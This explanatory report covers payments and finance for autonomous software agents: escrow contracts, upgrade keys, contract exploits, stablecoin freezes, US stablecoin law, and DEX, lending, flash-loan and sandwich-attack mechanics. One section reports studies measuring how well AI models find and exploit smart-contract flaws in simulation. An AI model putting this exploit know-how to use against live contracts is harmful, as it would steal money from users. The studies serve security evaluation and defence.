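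The evaluator can be a person, a smart contract or an AI system. A developer in the same *ERC-8183* thread described a trial in which three AI models checked a piece of work. Two accepted it and the third found too little evidence. Their combined score of 0.667 was below the threshold, so the system rejected the job. The draft provides no way to appeal a wrong decision. Another developer in the *ERC-8183* discussion proposed that providers post a bond, which would go to the client if the provider failed, and that several reviewers handle disputes. CryptoSlate fairly describes the design as narrower than its official title, "Agentic Commerce", implies.

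A client can also attach another contract, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps and can block them. Crapis and colleagues suggest using hooks for identity checks, among other things, so a client can still exclude programs without a verified owner from a job on an open blockchain. Hooks cannot block the refund after the deadline.

### Who can change or stop a contract

By default, nobody can change a contract's code once it is on the blockchain. Developers get around this with a proxy, a contract that holds the money and data but takes its instructions from a second contract. Whoever has the upgrade key can point the proxy to different instructions without changing its address or moving the money. A pause function lets an authorized address switch off some or all of a contract's functions.

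The sample code for ERC-8183 has an upgrade key, and whoever holds it could replace the escrow rules while the contract is holding other people's money. An administrator can also change the fees at any time, to as much as 100% of the payment. A provider could therefore finish a job for 100 USDC and receive nothing, without anyone breaking the contract's rules. Two programs have to check who can change the code before they rely on it.

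The largest contracts differ in whether anyone can change or pause them. Circle can upgrade and pause the USDC contract. Aave, a large lending service, lets its token holders vote on upgrades and gives a smaller group the power to pause it in an emergency. The main trading contracts of Uniswap, a large exchange, have no upgrade key. Salehi, Clark and Mannan found 8,225 upgradeable proxies on Ethereum in 2022, about half of which were each controlled by a single private key. Their count includes small contracts, so it doesn't show how common these powers are among the large ones.

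Administrative powers over a smart contract can protect users' money. When a thief attacked the lending service Venus in 2025, the developers paused it and quickly recovered the funds. Its token holders later voted to freeze another $3 million that the thief controlled. According to ForkLog, the thief lost money overall. But anyone who steals the keys gets the same powers. In the UXLINK theft the same year, attackers took over the project's administrative functions, emptied its wallets and created trillions of new tokens to sell.

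A court can also order whoever holds an upgrade key to use it. In February 2023, the company behind the Oasis app used its upgrade powers under an order from the High Court in London to take back about $225 million in assets linked to an earlier theft. Contracts without a key are harder for governments to control. In November 2024, a US appeals court ruled that the Treasury had no power to sanction Tornado Cash's unchangeable contracts because they were not property, since nobody could own or control them.

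On a small blockchain, the operators can undo a contract's actions even if the contract has no upgrade key. On August 30, 2026, an attacker drove up the price of a thinly traded token on the Cronos blockchain and used the token as collateral to borrow about $75 million from the lending service Tectonic. The attacker got about $6 million out before the operators halted the chain, according to White in *Crypto.com-affiliated Cronos blockchain halted after Tectonic theft*. Cronos has relatively few validators, and the exchange Crypto.com controls many of them. The validators discarded about 11,000 blocks, or nearly two hours of history, including every unrelated payment made in that time.

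Ethereum reversed a theft in 2016, after someone took 3.6 million ether from an investment fund called The DAO. Most participants adopted new software that moved the ether to a contract where investors could reclaim it. Those who objected kept running the old version, which still exists as Ethereum Classic. Daodu (2026), in *Crypto.com's Blockchain Rewound Two Hours to Undo a $74 Million Exploit*, argues that Bitcoin and Ethereum couldn't do the same, which is right if it means that no small group could do it overnight.

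### How flaws in the code become losses

If a flaw in a smart contract lets a stranger withdraw other people's money, the blockchain's nodes process the withdrawal like any other, and usually nobody can reverse it. A bank, by contrast, can refuse a withdrawal that looks wrong even if its software would allow it.

In November 2025, an attacker exploited a small rounding error to take $128 million from the trading service Balancer, according to Hacken (2025), a company that audits smart contracts. It was one of the largest such losses of the year. Another thief took $42 million from the exchange GMX that year but returned about 90% of it after negotiating a reward. Several of the year's largest thefts hit contracts that had already passed more than one audit.

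Still, flaws in contracts account for a fairly small part of what thieves take. Hacken put total cryptocurrency losses in 2025 at $4.0 billion, of which $512 million, or 12.8%, came from contract flaws. Stolen keys and other failures of access control accounted for 53%, and phishing accounted for another 24%. The research company Chainalysis counted $3.41 billion in thefts up to early December, according to The Block's *Crypto hacks hit $3.4 billion in 2025, attacks on individual wallets rise* (2025). The totals differ partly because companies disagree about what to include.

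The pattern continued in 2026. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* attributes 44 of the second quarter's 67 incidents to contract flaws, but 88.3% of the losses to compromised keys and signing systems. It puts losses from contract flaws at $87.7 million of the quarter's $764 million, or about $2 million per incident. Hacken's loss totals for the first two quarters add up to about $1.25 billion, close to the $1.31 billion that CertiK, another audit company, counted for the same period.

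*The Audit Gap in Blockchain Security* (Beyer, 2026) covers 218 attacks from January 2022 to March 2026, which caused losses of about $7.76 billion. The average loss was nearly $36 million, far more than the typical contract flaw cost in the second quarter of 2026. For a program that holds $500, a stolen key is probably a bigger danger than a contract flaw, but a program that deposits its money in a contract takes on both risks.

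### AI agents that search for flaws

Smart contracts are convenient for testing AI models because their code is often public, researchers can run attacks on a copy of the blockchain, and success can be measured in money. In a late 2025 study for the AI company Anthropic, Xiao, Killian and colleagues collected 405 contracts that thieves had exploited between 2020 and 2025. They gave ten AI models up to eight attempts per contract, each lasting up to an hour, to find the flaw and take the money in simulation. Between them, the models succeeded on 207 contracts, worth $550.1 million.

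The models' training data might have included accounts of some of these thefts. But three of the models together still succeeded on 19 of 34 contracts that thieves exploited only after that data ended, for a total of $4.6 million. The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, succeeded on 13 of the 20 contracts that were new to it. Two contracts accounted for 92% of the value.

The researchers also tried two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known flaws. Each model found two new flaws, and the exploits were worth $3,694 in total. Running one of the models, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, so an attacker would barely have broken even. The researchers could not find a way to contact the developer of one flawed contract. Four days after a model found the flaw in that contract, a real attacker found it too and took about $1,000.

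In February 2026, OpenAI and the investment company Paradigm released EVMbench, which tests whether agents can find, fix and exploit serious flaws from 40 past audits. The best scores were 45.6% for finding flaws, 41.5% for fixing them and 72% for exploiting them, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) gives an updated exploitation score of 71.0%, on a slightly smaller set of 117 flaws. GPT-5, released about six months earlier, scored 33.3%. OpenAI notes that widely used contracts get more scrutiny than those in the test and may be harder to exploit.

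Peng and colleagues suspected the results were inflated, since most of the audits predated the models and might have been in their training data. In March 2026, they tested agents on 22 real thefts that took place after the models' release. The best agent identified 65% of the flaws, but none of the 110 attempts at a complete theft made a profit. The agents got no hints and had to obtain the tokens for the attack themselves, whereas each agent in the Anthropic study started with a million units of the blockchain's currency.

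A newer model did much better within three months. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, used an updated version of the Anthropic test with 12 flaws reported in 2026, after the models' training data ended. Claude Mythos Preview exploited all 12, worth $35 million in simulation, about 75% more than the next-best model. The test was designed differently from Peng and colleagues', so the scores aren't directly comparable, but the result strongly suggests that AI models can exploit flaws as well as find them.

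There is less evidence from real thefts. According to *When Verified Source Becomes Attack Input* (2026), the security company Halborn saw signs that the Balancer attacker had used an AI assistant, but those signs don't show how much the assistant contributed.

Developers can use the same models to check their own code, but they have to find every flaw to be safe from an attacker who needs only one. According to Mansouri's *AI Smart Contract Audit*, the audit company Dedaub tested AI agents in November 2026 on code from eight of its past audits, and the agents again missed some of the problems. Dedaub sells audits by people, so it has an interest in that result. Finding a flaw after release also helps less if nobody can change the contract. As attacks get cheaper, developers have more reason to keep an upgrade key, and users then have to trust whoever holds it.

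### Who is bound by the agreement

A smart contract isn't always a legal contract. The code may carry out an agreement that the parties made elsewhere, or there may be no agreement at all. But courts don't generally reject an agreement just because it was made by software. Under the US E-SIGN Act of 2000, a contract formed by automated programs can be valid as long as each program's actions are legally attributable to the person the contract would bind. In 2021, the Law Commission, which advises the government on the law of England and Wales, concluded that existing law could handle smart contracts without new legislation.

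Legal scholars have been more doubtful that code can replace the rest of contract law. Mik (2017), in *Smart contracts*, questioned whether parties could reduce their whole relationship to code. In the escrow example, the contract ran exactly as written and paid the seller for a file of gibberish. A court could still rule that the seller had promised usable records and order a refund. But the court couldn't reverse the payment, so it would have to find the seller and compel them to pay.

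A program can't be that seller in law because it isn't a legal person. It can't be sued, and it can't own property that a court could seize to enforce a judgment. Legislation gives companies these capacities, but no major legal system has done the same for software. Idaho and Utah have passed laws against recognizing AI as a legal person.

Courts look for the people or companies behind the program. In April 2017, a fault at the exchange Quoine let the trading firm B2C2's software sell ether at about 250 times the market price. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. Singapore's highest court ruled for B2C2 in 2020, holding that the trades were binding contracts between the exchange's customers. To decide whether B2C2 had known about the mistake, the judges asked what its programmer had known when writing the software. This test works for software that follows fixed rules, but it is less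 clear whose knowledge counts when an AI agent makes an offer that nobody wrote or foresaw.

Operators can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming the software. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's argument, that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Backers of a project may also be liable even if no company runs it. Later that year, a federal judge in California allowed a lawsuit to proceed on the theory that large investors in Lido, a service run by votes of its token holders, were general partners and so personally liable.

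If nobody knows who runs the program, a valid claim may be worth little. English courts have let victims of cryptocurrency theft serve legal papers by sending a token to the thief's address, but this doesn't reveal who has the key. Few people would go to court over 100 USDC even if they knew whom to sue. In a small deal between anonymous programs, each side can realistically count only on money the other has already locked in a contract.

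## How stablecoins work and who can freeze them

### Why a program would hold dollars

A program that rents servers or buys data usually owes dollars, so ether's price swings are a risk to its budget. If it had set aside $1,000 in ether for server bills at the end of October 2026, when ether was worth about $2,217, that ether would have been worth $599 by December 5. Bitcoin's price also swings too much for this purpose. Stablecoins remove most of this risk, and one of them, USDC, is the usual currency for x402 payments. However, a program that holds stablecoins normally earns no interest, because the issuer keeps what its reserves earn. The program also depends on the issuer, which can block its payments.

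### From a dollar to a coin and back

Suppose a trading firm wants 1 million USDC. It opens an account with Circle, which checks the firm's identity much as a bank would. The firm wires $1 million, and Circle adds the money to its reserves, which it keeps mostly in short-term US government debt and similar assets. An address with permission to create USDC then calls the token contract's mint function, which adds 1 million to the firm's balance and to the total supply.

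The firm sells the coins on an exchange, and they start to circulate. A program might receive 50 USDC for a job and pay 20 to another program. Neither needs an account with Circle. The contract checks the signature, the balance and whether Circle has blocked either address. Circle can see both addresses, as anyone can, but doesn't necessarily know who controls them.

Eventually some of the coins reach another verified customer, who sends them to Circle. Circle destroys, or "burns", the coins and wires the customer one dollar for each.

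A program with no person or company behind it can't redeem coins for dollars with the issuer, and neither can most people. Tether, which issues the largest stablecoin, USDT, redeems only for verified customers and sets a minimum of $100,000. Everyone else has to sell their coins to another buyer, and the price stays close to a dollar because some firms can redeem. If USDT falls to 99 cents, a verified firm can buy 10 million coins for $9.9 million, redeem them for $10 million and keep $90,000 after Tether's 0.1% fee. Its buying pushes the price back up. When the price is above a dollar, the same firms get new coins from Tether and sell them, which pushes the price back down.

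### When a coin loses its peg

These trades hold the price at its peg, the value the coin is supposed to keep, only while the firms trust the issuer to pay promptly. They had reason to doubt this on Friday, March 10, 2023, when Silicon Valley Bank failed while holding $3.3 billion of the roughly $40 billion in reserves that Circle kept for USDC. Even if Circle had lost all of that money, the remaining reserves would have covered about 92 cents per coin, but the price fell to about 87 cents on Saturday. Banks were closed, so nobody could redeem until Monday, and Coinbase had paused its own conversions of USDC into dollars. On Sunday the US government promised to protect all the bank's depositors, and by Monday USDC was back near a dollar.

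The drop in price would have made little difference to a program whose suppliers charged in USDC, but a program that needed $100 in cash that Saturday would have had to sell about 115 USDC.

Coins without reserves have done much worse. TerraUSD, which had a supply of about $18 billion, relied on a promise that holders could always exchange one coin for a dollar's worth of a sister token, Luna. In May 2022 many holders did so at once. Each exchange created more Luna, which lowered Luna's price, so the next exchange had to create even more. Both tokens became almost worthless within days.

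### What happens in a freeze

The USDT contract stores a list of blocked addresses alongside everyone's balances. To freeze an address, Tether sends a transaction that calls a function named addBlackList, and the block takes effect once the transaction is on the blockchain. Suppose the address belongs to a program with 500 USDT. The program still has its private key, and its balance still reads 500. But when it tries to pay a supplier 20 USDT, the contract finds the sender on the list and rejects the transfer, and the program still pays the gas fee.

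Tether can then call another function, destroyBlackFunds, to reduce the blocked balance to zero. It can create the same number of coins at a different address, for example to repay the victim of a theft.

Freezing a large sum is no harder than freezing a small one. On October 29, 2026, a single transaction froze 175 million USDT for a fee of about 0.034 ether, according to Whale Alert (2026), which tracks large transfers. The fee was worth about $75.

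The two largest stablecoins treat blocked addresses differently. A blocked address can't send or receive USDC, but it can still receive USDT. *The Tether Freeze Regime*, an analysis by the blockchain data company Bitquery, found that 29% of the addresses Tether had frozen received more USDT afterwards, $918 million in all. The payers' wallets showed an ordinary completed payment. The USDT contract has a public function that returns whether an address is blocked, and a program could call it before every payment, so Bitquery's claim that nothing on the blockchain warned the payers is too strong.

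Accounts differ on how many people have to approve a freeze. Bitquery describes a single key that Tether holds. BlockSec, a security company, refers in *$1.26 Billion Frozen* to freezes that need several signatures, and warns that some suspects watch for freeze requests and move their money before the freeze takes effect. Both can be right, since the one address that controls the contract can be a multisignature wallet.

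### How many addresses, and how quickly

By August 12, 2026, Tether had frozen 11,045 addresses on Ethereum and on Tron, a blockchain popular for USDT because transfers are cheap. The addresses held $5.85 billion when Tether froze them. It had destroyed $1.43 billion of this and released 1,303 of the addresses. Freezes rose from 715 in 2023 to 4,166 in 2025 (BlockSec counted 4,163 addresses for 2025), with another 3,061 in the first seven and a half months of 2026.

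Circle freezes much less than Tether. On Ethereum it had blocked 808 addresses, while Tether had blocked 3,058. Both numbers used to be far lower. *CeFi vs. DeFi* (2021), an academic comparison of traditional and decentralized finance, found 449 blocked addresses in the USDT contract and only 8 in Circle's. The gap was even wider in dollars. *Stablecoin Freezes 2023–2025*, by AMLBot, which sells compliance tools, put Tether's freezes over those three years at $3.29 billion. Circle's came to about $109 million, according to crypto.news' *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge*.

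On October 29, 2026, thieves with suspected links to North Korea emptied wallets at Binance, the largest cryptocurrency exchange. 24/7 Wall St. put the loss at $6.4 billion. Tether froze about $1.57 billion of it, according to *Tether and Circle Froze $2.3 Billion in Hours After the Binance Hack* (Daodu, 2026). *How Circle and Tether Froze Billions From the Binance Hack* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that Circle froze $823 million, more than seven times what it had frozen in the previous three calendar years. Smaller issuers also froze funds, including Ripple, which froze about $40 million of its own stablecoin. Chowdhary gives an estimate of $3 billion to $4 billion for the remaining loss.

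An executive at the investigations company TRM Labs said in EconoTimes' *Tether and Circle Froze About $2.4 Billion in Binance Theft Funds* (2026) that the two issuers acted within roughly the first hour. Most freezes come much later, and in 2026 only about one in five took place within a week of the address first receiving money. Bitquery grouped Tether's freezes by this delay and calculated how much of the money had left each address before the freeze.

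| Time from first payment to freeze | Share already gone, Ethereum | Share already gone, Tron |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 7 days | 41.0% | 71.9% |
| 8 to 30 days | 71.9% | 82.1% |
| 31 to 180 days | 71.7% | 94.8% |
| More than 180 days | 88.3% | 99.2% |

Bitquery concludes that success depends almost entirely on speed. The table probably overstates the effect of speed, because an address in use for six months has also had more time to spend money for ordinary reasons. But a thief who acts quickly has a good chance of moving funds to an exchange or converting them into a coin that nobody can freeze.

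The blockchain records each freeze but not who asked for it. Tether coordinated with US law enforcement on more than 2,800 of the 7,268 addresses it blocked from 2023 to 2025, or about 39%, according to crypto.news. Police elsewhere, courts and Tether's own staff presumably account for the rest. Bitquery found that 180 addresses on the US Treasury's sanctions list had held USDT. Tether had frozen all of them, but they made up less than 2% of all the addresses it had frozen.

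### Recovered money and wrongly frozen money

The Binance theft is a strong argument for freezing. Once stolen coins have moved, the issuer is often the only party able to stop them, and without a freeze function Binance would have had to find another $2.4 billion. Some critics think issuers do too little. *Cryptocurrency giant Tether is wildly profitable*, from the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, reported that wallets of the Cambodian group Huione kept moving huge sums in USDT even as the US Treasury acted to cut Huione off from American banks for laundering billions of dollars.

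The main argument against freezing is that an issuer can punish the wrong person, who may have no one to appeal to. Daodu points out that a blocked address may belong to someone who unknowingly accepted stolen coins in a private trade. A program is especially exposed to this risk because it can't refuse an incoming payment and may deal with hundreds of strangers a day.

Bitquery treats all 1,303 released addresses, about 12% of the total, as mistaken freezes because only four had ever carried a label linking them to crime, a rate 12 to 19 times lower than among the addresses that remain frozen. But the labels cover few addresses, and were also missing from 94% of the still-frozen addresses on Tron and 96% of those on Ethereum. Some releases may also have followed a settlement, or the end of an investigation that had been reasonable to open. So 12% can't be read as an error rate, and the true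 rate could even be higher, since some wrongly frozen addresses may never have been released.

Half of the Ethereum addresses that Tether unfroze had been frozen for 386 days or more. On Tron, the median was 49 days. Bitquery found no published appeals procedure from Tether. Owners of small balances are probably worst off, because a lawyer would cost more than they could recover. On Tron, 18% of the frozen addresses that held any USDT had less than $1,000.

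A few owners have challenged freezes in court. In 2025 a Texas company, Riverstone Consultancy, sued Tether for freezing about $44.7 million at the request of Bulgarian police, who it said had bypassed the proper legal channels. In May of that year, Circle froze about $57.6 million under a US court order in a lawsuit over LIBRA, a token that Argentina's president had promoted. A federal judge lifted that freeze in August after hearing the defendants' arguments.

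Governments can also use the blocklist for foreign policy. In January 2026 Tether froze $182 million at five Tron addresses at law enforcement's request, according to The Block's *Tether freezes $182 million in USDT tied to five Tron addresses* (2026). *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), a study of emergency powers over blockchains, links those addresses to Venezuela's state oil company, which was under US sanctions. Whether the freeze was law enforcement or political pressure depends on one's view of the sanctions. The Tornado Cash freeze is harder to defend, because Circle blocked the service's addresses in August 2022, freezing about $75,000 of users' money, to comply with sanctions that an appeals court later found partly unlawful.

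If Tether blocked the address of a shared contract, such as an exchange contract, every user with USDT in it would lose access to their coins, even those who had done nothing wrong. *CeFi vs. DeFi* points out that this gives thieves a reason to deposit stolen coins in such contracts, since blocking the thieves' own addresses would not freeze those coins.

For an ordinary holder, the risk is still small. About 74.7 million Tron addresses hold USDT, according to *A Behavioral Map of Stablecoins*, a market survey by the data company Dune. Tether has frozen 7,987 Tron addresses to date, or roughly one for every 9,400 that now hold USDT. A program can limit its loss from a freeze by using separate addresses for different customers and splitting its savings between two issuers' coins.

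### What US law requires

In July 2025 the United States passed its first major law on stablecoins, the GENIUS Act. It allows only companies with federal or state approval to issue payment stablecoins, which are coins for payments that the issuer must redeem at a fixed value. Most of its requirements don't take effect until January 18, 2027, and regulators have finished only some of the detailed rules.

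| Subject | What the Act or rule requires | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reserves | At least $1 in specified liquid assets for each $1 of coins, with monthly disclosure | Final rule for issuers under the main federal bank regulator, effective January 18, 2027 |
| Redemption | Standards for paying holders back | Covered by the same final rule |
| Identity checks | Issuers identify their direct customers | Proposed in June 2026 |
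| Freezing and sanctions | Issuers can block illegal transactions and carry out orders to freeze, seize or destroy coins | Rule proposed in April 2026; the Act's own requirement starts January 18, 2027 |
| Exchanges and foreign coins | Limits on which coins exchanges can offer to people in the US | Proposed in August 2026 |

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, the bank regulator, published its final stablecoin rule in October. It leaves money laundering and sanctions to a separate rule, according to *OCC Issues Final Rule Implementing GENIUS Act Stablecoin Framework* (2026). According to *GENIUS Act Enacted Establishing a Regulatory Framework for Payment Stablecoins*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, holders will have first claim on a failed issuer's reserves and, if those fall short, will rank ahead of all its other creditors for the rest. This should reduce holders'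 losses in a collapse, but it wouldn't have let anyone redeem USDC over that weekend in March 2023.

For software, the proposal on identity checks matters most. In June the Treasury and the banking regulators proposed limiting the checks to people who deal directly with an issuer. They called a requirement to identify every holder unfeasible and provisionally rejected it (Sanneh, 2026, *Treasury, agencies propose KYC rule for stablecoin issuers*). If the final rule keeps this limit, a program will still be able to receive and spend USDC without identifying itself to Circle.

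Issuers use the blocklist to do much of what identity checks would otherwise do. The Treasury Department's April proposal, *Permitted Payment Stablecoin Issuer Anti-Money Laundering/Countering the Financing of Terrorism Program* (2026), would require issuers to be able to "block, freeze, and reject" illegal transactions. *FinCEN and OFAC Propose Rule for Payment Stablecoin Issuers* (2026), a guide by the law firm Orrick, adds that the required sanctions program would cover a coin's full life, including when it is held by people who are not the issuer's customers. So an American issuer could not legally offer a payment stablecoin without a freeze function once the Act takes effect.

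The Act gives holders some protection against careless orders. U.S. Congress' *119th Congress Public Law 27* defines a "lawful order" as a final and valid order from a court or an authorized federal agency. The order must also identify the coins or accounts with reasonable precision and be open to review or appeal. But the definition doesn't cover freezes that an issuer can still make on its own initiative or after an informal request from the police. *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* notes that Circle's terms for USDC reserve the right to freeze coins at "Blocked Addresses".

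Until January, older laws apply. US companies such as Circle already have to follow sanctions and obey court orders. Tether is based in El Salvador, so US law reaches it less directly, though its record on sanctioned addresses suggests this makes little practical difference. The Act will also bar US exchanges from offering a foreign issuer's coin unless the issuer can and will comply with lawful orders. In August the Treasury proposed rules on exchanges' liability. *Treasury stablecoin proposal casts broad compliance net* (Sanneh, 2026) reports that the proposal raised new questions about foreign coins.

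### Coins with no freeze function

A program can avoid this risk by using a dollar stablecoin that has no blocklist. Most of these coins are backed by cryptocurrency instead of money in a bank.

| Coin | What backs it | Supply, end of June 2026 | Who can freeze a holder's coins |
|---|---|---|---|
| USDT | Reserves held by Tether | About $190 billion | Tether |
| USDC | Reserves held by Circle | About $72 billion | Circle |
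| USDS | Loans against cryptocurrency, other stablecoins and conventional assets | About $7 billion | Nobody at present, but token holders can vote to change the contract |
| DAI | The same pool as USDS | Under $5 billion | Nobody |
| USDe | Cryptocurrency, offset by bets that its price will fall, and other stablecoins | Under $5 billion | Nobody for the basic coin; its issuer, Ethena, for the version that earns interest |
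| LUSD | Ether | Under $0.1 billion in 2025 | Nobody |

DAI is the oldest large example. To create 100 DAI against ether, a user locks about $150 of ether in a smart contract. The extra $50 protects the coin's value if ether falls. A 40% fall, like the one between late October and December 5, would leave the collateral worth only $90, so the contract has to sell it well before its value drops that far. Creating each dollar of DAI therefore ties up $1.50, whereas Circle needs only $1, which helps explain why coins of this kind have stayed small.

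The DAI system gave up some of its independence to keep DAI's price steady. When ether crashed in March 2020, borrowers rushed to buy DAI to repay their loans, and its price rose well above a dollar. The people who ran the system then accepted USDC as collateral, and later let anyone exchange USDC for DAI one for one. The price became much steadier, but by early 2023 USDC backed about half of all DAI. When USDC fell that March, DAI fell with it. Circle still can't freeze one program's DAI, but it could freeze the USDC that the system holds, and every DAI holder would then have less collateral backing their coins.

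LUSD avoids this dependence. Its only collateral is ether, and nobody can change its contracts. Anyone can exchange 1 LUSD for a dollar's worth of ether, less a fee, which stops the price from falling far below $1. The price can rise further, to about $1.10, before creating and selling new coins becomes a sure profit, because creating 100 LUSD takes at least $110 of ether. So few coins are in circulation that a large order also moves the price. Hardly any sellers accept LUSD directly, so a program could save in it but would usually have to swap it for USDC before paying a bill.

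Ether can sometimes be frozen too. After the Binance theft, a council with emergency powers over the layer 2 network Arbitrum froze 8,425 ether there, worth about $19 million. Ethereum's own blockchain has no such council.

Issuers can probably freeze about nine of every ten dollars held in stablecoins. Dune put the whole market at about $312 billion at the end of June. USDT and USDC made up 83% of that, which is the minimum share that can be frozen. USDS, DAI and USDe together came to at most $17 billion, or a little over 5%, so the share would be about 95% if every other coin had a freeze function. Nobody seems to have checked all of the more than 200 smaller coins that make up the rest of the market, but most of the larger ones, such as PayPal's PYUSD and Ripple's RLUSD, belong to companies that can freeze them.

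## How programs trade, borrow and lend without an account

### Trading with a pool of tokens

A program that gets paid in ether or saves in LUSD usually has to swap it for USDC before it can pay a bill. A conventional exchange would require an account and match the program's order with another customer's. A decentralized exchange lets the program trade with a smart contract that holds a pool of two tokens and sets the price by a formula. Other users supply the tokens and share the trading fees. According to Uniswap's documentation, anyone can trade on it, add tokens to a pool or open a new one, and nobody can pause its core contracts.

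The basic formula is

x × y = k

where x and y are the amounts of the two tokens in the pool, and k is a number that stays the same after each trade, ignoring fees. Suppose a pool holds 1,000 ether and 2,000,000 USDC, which implies a price of 2,000 USDC per ether. Then k is 2 billion. If a program pays in 20,000 USDC, the pool has 2,020,000 USDC and must end up with 2,000,000,000 / 2,020,000 = 990.10 ether. The program receives the other 9.90 ether, at an average price of 2,020 USDC.

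| USDC paid in | Ether received | Average price | Price after the trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 9.90 | 2,020 | 2,040 |
| 200,000 | 90.9 | 2,200 | 2,420 |
| 2,000,000 | 500 | 4,000 | 8,000 |

A payment equal to 1% of the pool's USDC raises the average price by 1%, and a payment equal to 10% raises it by 10%. If the program will accept an increase of no more than 0.5%, it can spend at most 10,000 USDC in this pool, however much it owns. The same limit applies to selling, so a program with a large holding of an obscure token may be able to sell only a little of it near the quoted price.

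Splitting a large order into ten smaller ones doesn't help if they go through one after another, because the pool ends up in the same state. It helps to wait between them. A large purchase leaves ether more expensive in the pool than elsewhere, and other traders can profit by selling ether to the pool until the gap closes. The formula doesn't include prices from anywhere else, so Uniswap depends on this trading, called arbitrage, to keep its prices close to the market's.

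Uniswap's older pools charge a 0.30% fee, which adds $60 to the cost of the 20,000 USDC purchase. Newer versions let suppliers limit their tokens to a range of prices, so the same amount of money can absorb larger trades near the current price.

### Borrowing against collateral

Lending services also use pools. Some users deposit tokens, others borrow them, and the interest rate rises as less remains in the pool. On November 10, 2026, the largest of these services, Aave, held assets worth $16.36 billion and had $11.89 billion in outstanding loans, according to EconoTimes' *Aave’s Lending Markets Hold $16.36 Billion in TVL* (2026). A program with spare USDC can deposit it there and earn interest. But it can withdraw only money that nobody has borrowed, so it may have to wait.

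To borrow, a program first deposits collateral worth more than the loan. Aave measures how safe the loan is by its health factor:

health factor = value of collateral × liquidation threshold / debt

The liquidation threshold is the share of the collateral's value that the debt can reach before other people may force a sale. Suppose a program deposits $10,000 of ether with a threshold of 80% and borrows $7,000. Its health factor is 10,000 × 0.8 / 7,000 = 1.14, and would fall to 1 if the ether lost 12.5% of its value, leaving it worth $8,750. Ether's drop of 11.3% between the afternoon of December 4 and the next day's close would have lowered this loan's health factor to 1.01.

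According to Aave's developer documentation, when the health factor falls below 1, anyone can repay some or all of the debt and take collateral worth slightly more in return. Under the rules in Aave's *Health Factor*, this liquidator can repay only up to half the debt if the health factor is above 0.95 and the debt and collateral are each worth at least $2,000. Otherwise, the liquidator can repay all of it. If ether falls 13% and the liquidator's bonus is 5%, the liquidator repays $3,500 and takes $3,675 of ether. The borrower then has $5,025 of ether and a debt of $3,500, which raises the health factor to 1.15. The liquidation costs the borrower $175.

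Aave Labs' *Aave V4's New Liquidation Engine* reports nearly 295,000 liquidations since the service started, worth over $3.3 billion. A program can monitor its health factor all night and add collateral in time, which a human borrower may not manage. It still needs the extra collateral, and enough ether for gas when many other borrowers are also trying to add collateral.

The collateral replaces the information a bank would want about a borrower. A bank can check someone's income and sue them if they stop paying, but a lending contract has only an address. A program that defaulted could generate another address for free and borrow again. *DeFi risks and the decentralisation illusion* (2021), from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which is owned by central banks, gives this lack of trust as one reason for demanding excess collateral and the volatility of cryptocurrency as another.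 In *DeFi lending*, a later BIS bulletin, Aramonte, Doerr and colleagues (2022) asked whether the result was "intermediation without information".

Software with no assets therefore can't acquire any by borrowing. A program that already has ether can use a loan to pay a bill in dollars without selling the ether, or to increase its bet on ether's price. It could spend the borrowed $7,000 on more ether, deposit that, borrow $4,900 and continue until it held about $33,000 of ether against $23,000 of debt. The health factor would still be 1.14, but a 12.5% fall in ether's price would wipe out about 42% of the program's original $10,000.

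Some platforms also offer unsecured loans through "credit delegation", but according to the BIS paper, the parties often already know each other outside the blockchain. To get such a loan, a program would therefore need somebody willing to vouch for it.

### Loans that last for one transaction

A flash loan needs no collateral, because the borrower must repay it within the same transaction. The lending contract sends the tokens and runs the borrower's code. When that code finishes, the contract checks whether the borrower has repaid the loan plus a fee. If not, the whole transaction fails, which undoes the loan, so the lender loses nothing.

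Suppose a second pool holds 1,000 ether and 2,100,000 USDC, so ether costs 5% more there than in the first pool. A program can borrow 20,000 USDC, buy 9.90 ether from the first pool and sell it to the second for 20,588 USDC. It repays the loan and keeps the remaining $588, minus about $120 in trading fees and a small loan fee. If another trader closes the gap first, the program can't repay the loan, so the transaction fails and the program loses only the gas.

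A flash loan can't last longer than one transaction, because a later transaction can't undo an earlier one. If the program had until the next block to repay, the network would already have recorded the loan, and the program could keep the money. A program therefore can't use a flash loan to pay ordinary bills, such as server rent, unless it gets the money back before the transaction ends.

A flash loan lets a program with almost no money earn some, if it finds a sure profit before anyone else does. The largest provider had made about $5.5 billion of these loans by late 2021, according to the BIS paper. *Who to regulate?*, a European Central Bank working paper by Born, Gati and colleagues, describes attackers who use flash loans to borrow enough voting tokens to pass a malicious proposal and steal a project's funds. In April 2022 an attacker drained $182 million from the stablecoin project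 Beanstalk in this way.

### Bots that trade against everyone else

Trading bots are the oldest large class of programs on these markets. Most pursue maximal extractable value (MEV), which is profit from influencing which transactions go into a block and in what order. Some arbitrage between pools, some liquidate loans, and others carry out sandwich attacks, which take money directly from slower traders.

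A sandwich attack in the earlier pool of 1,000 ether and 2,000,000 USDC could work as follows. A program offers 20,000 USDC and expects 9.90 ether, but agrees to accept as little as 9.80 because the price can move while it waits. A bot sees the pending order and pays a block builder to put one trade before it and another after it. The bot first buys ether with 10,000 USDC, which raises the price. The program then gets 9.803 ether for its 20,000 USDC, and its purchase raises the price further. Finally, the bot sells its ether for 10,199 USDC. It makes $199, less about $60 in pool fees, and the program gets about $196 less ether than it expected. A higher minimum would reduce what the bot could take, but the purchase would also fail more often when the price moved for ordinary reasons.

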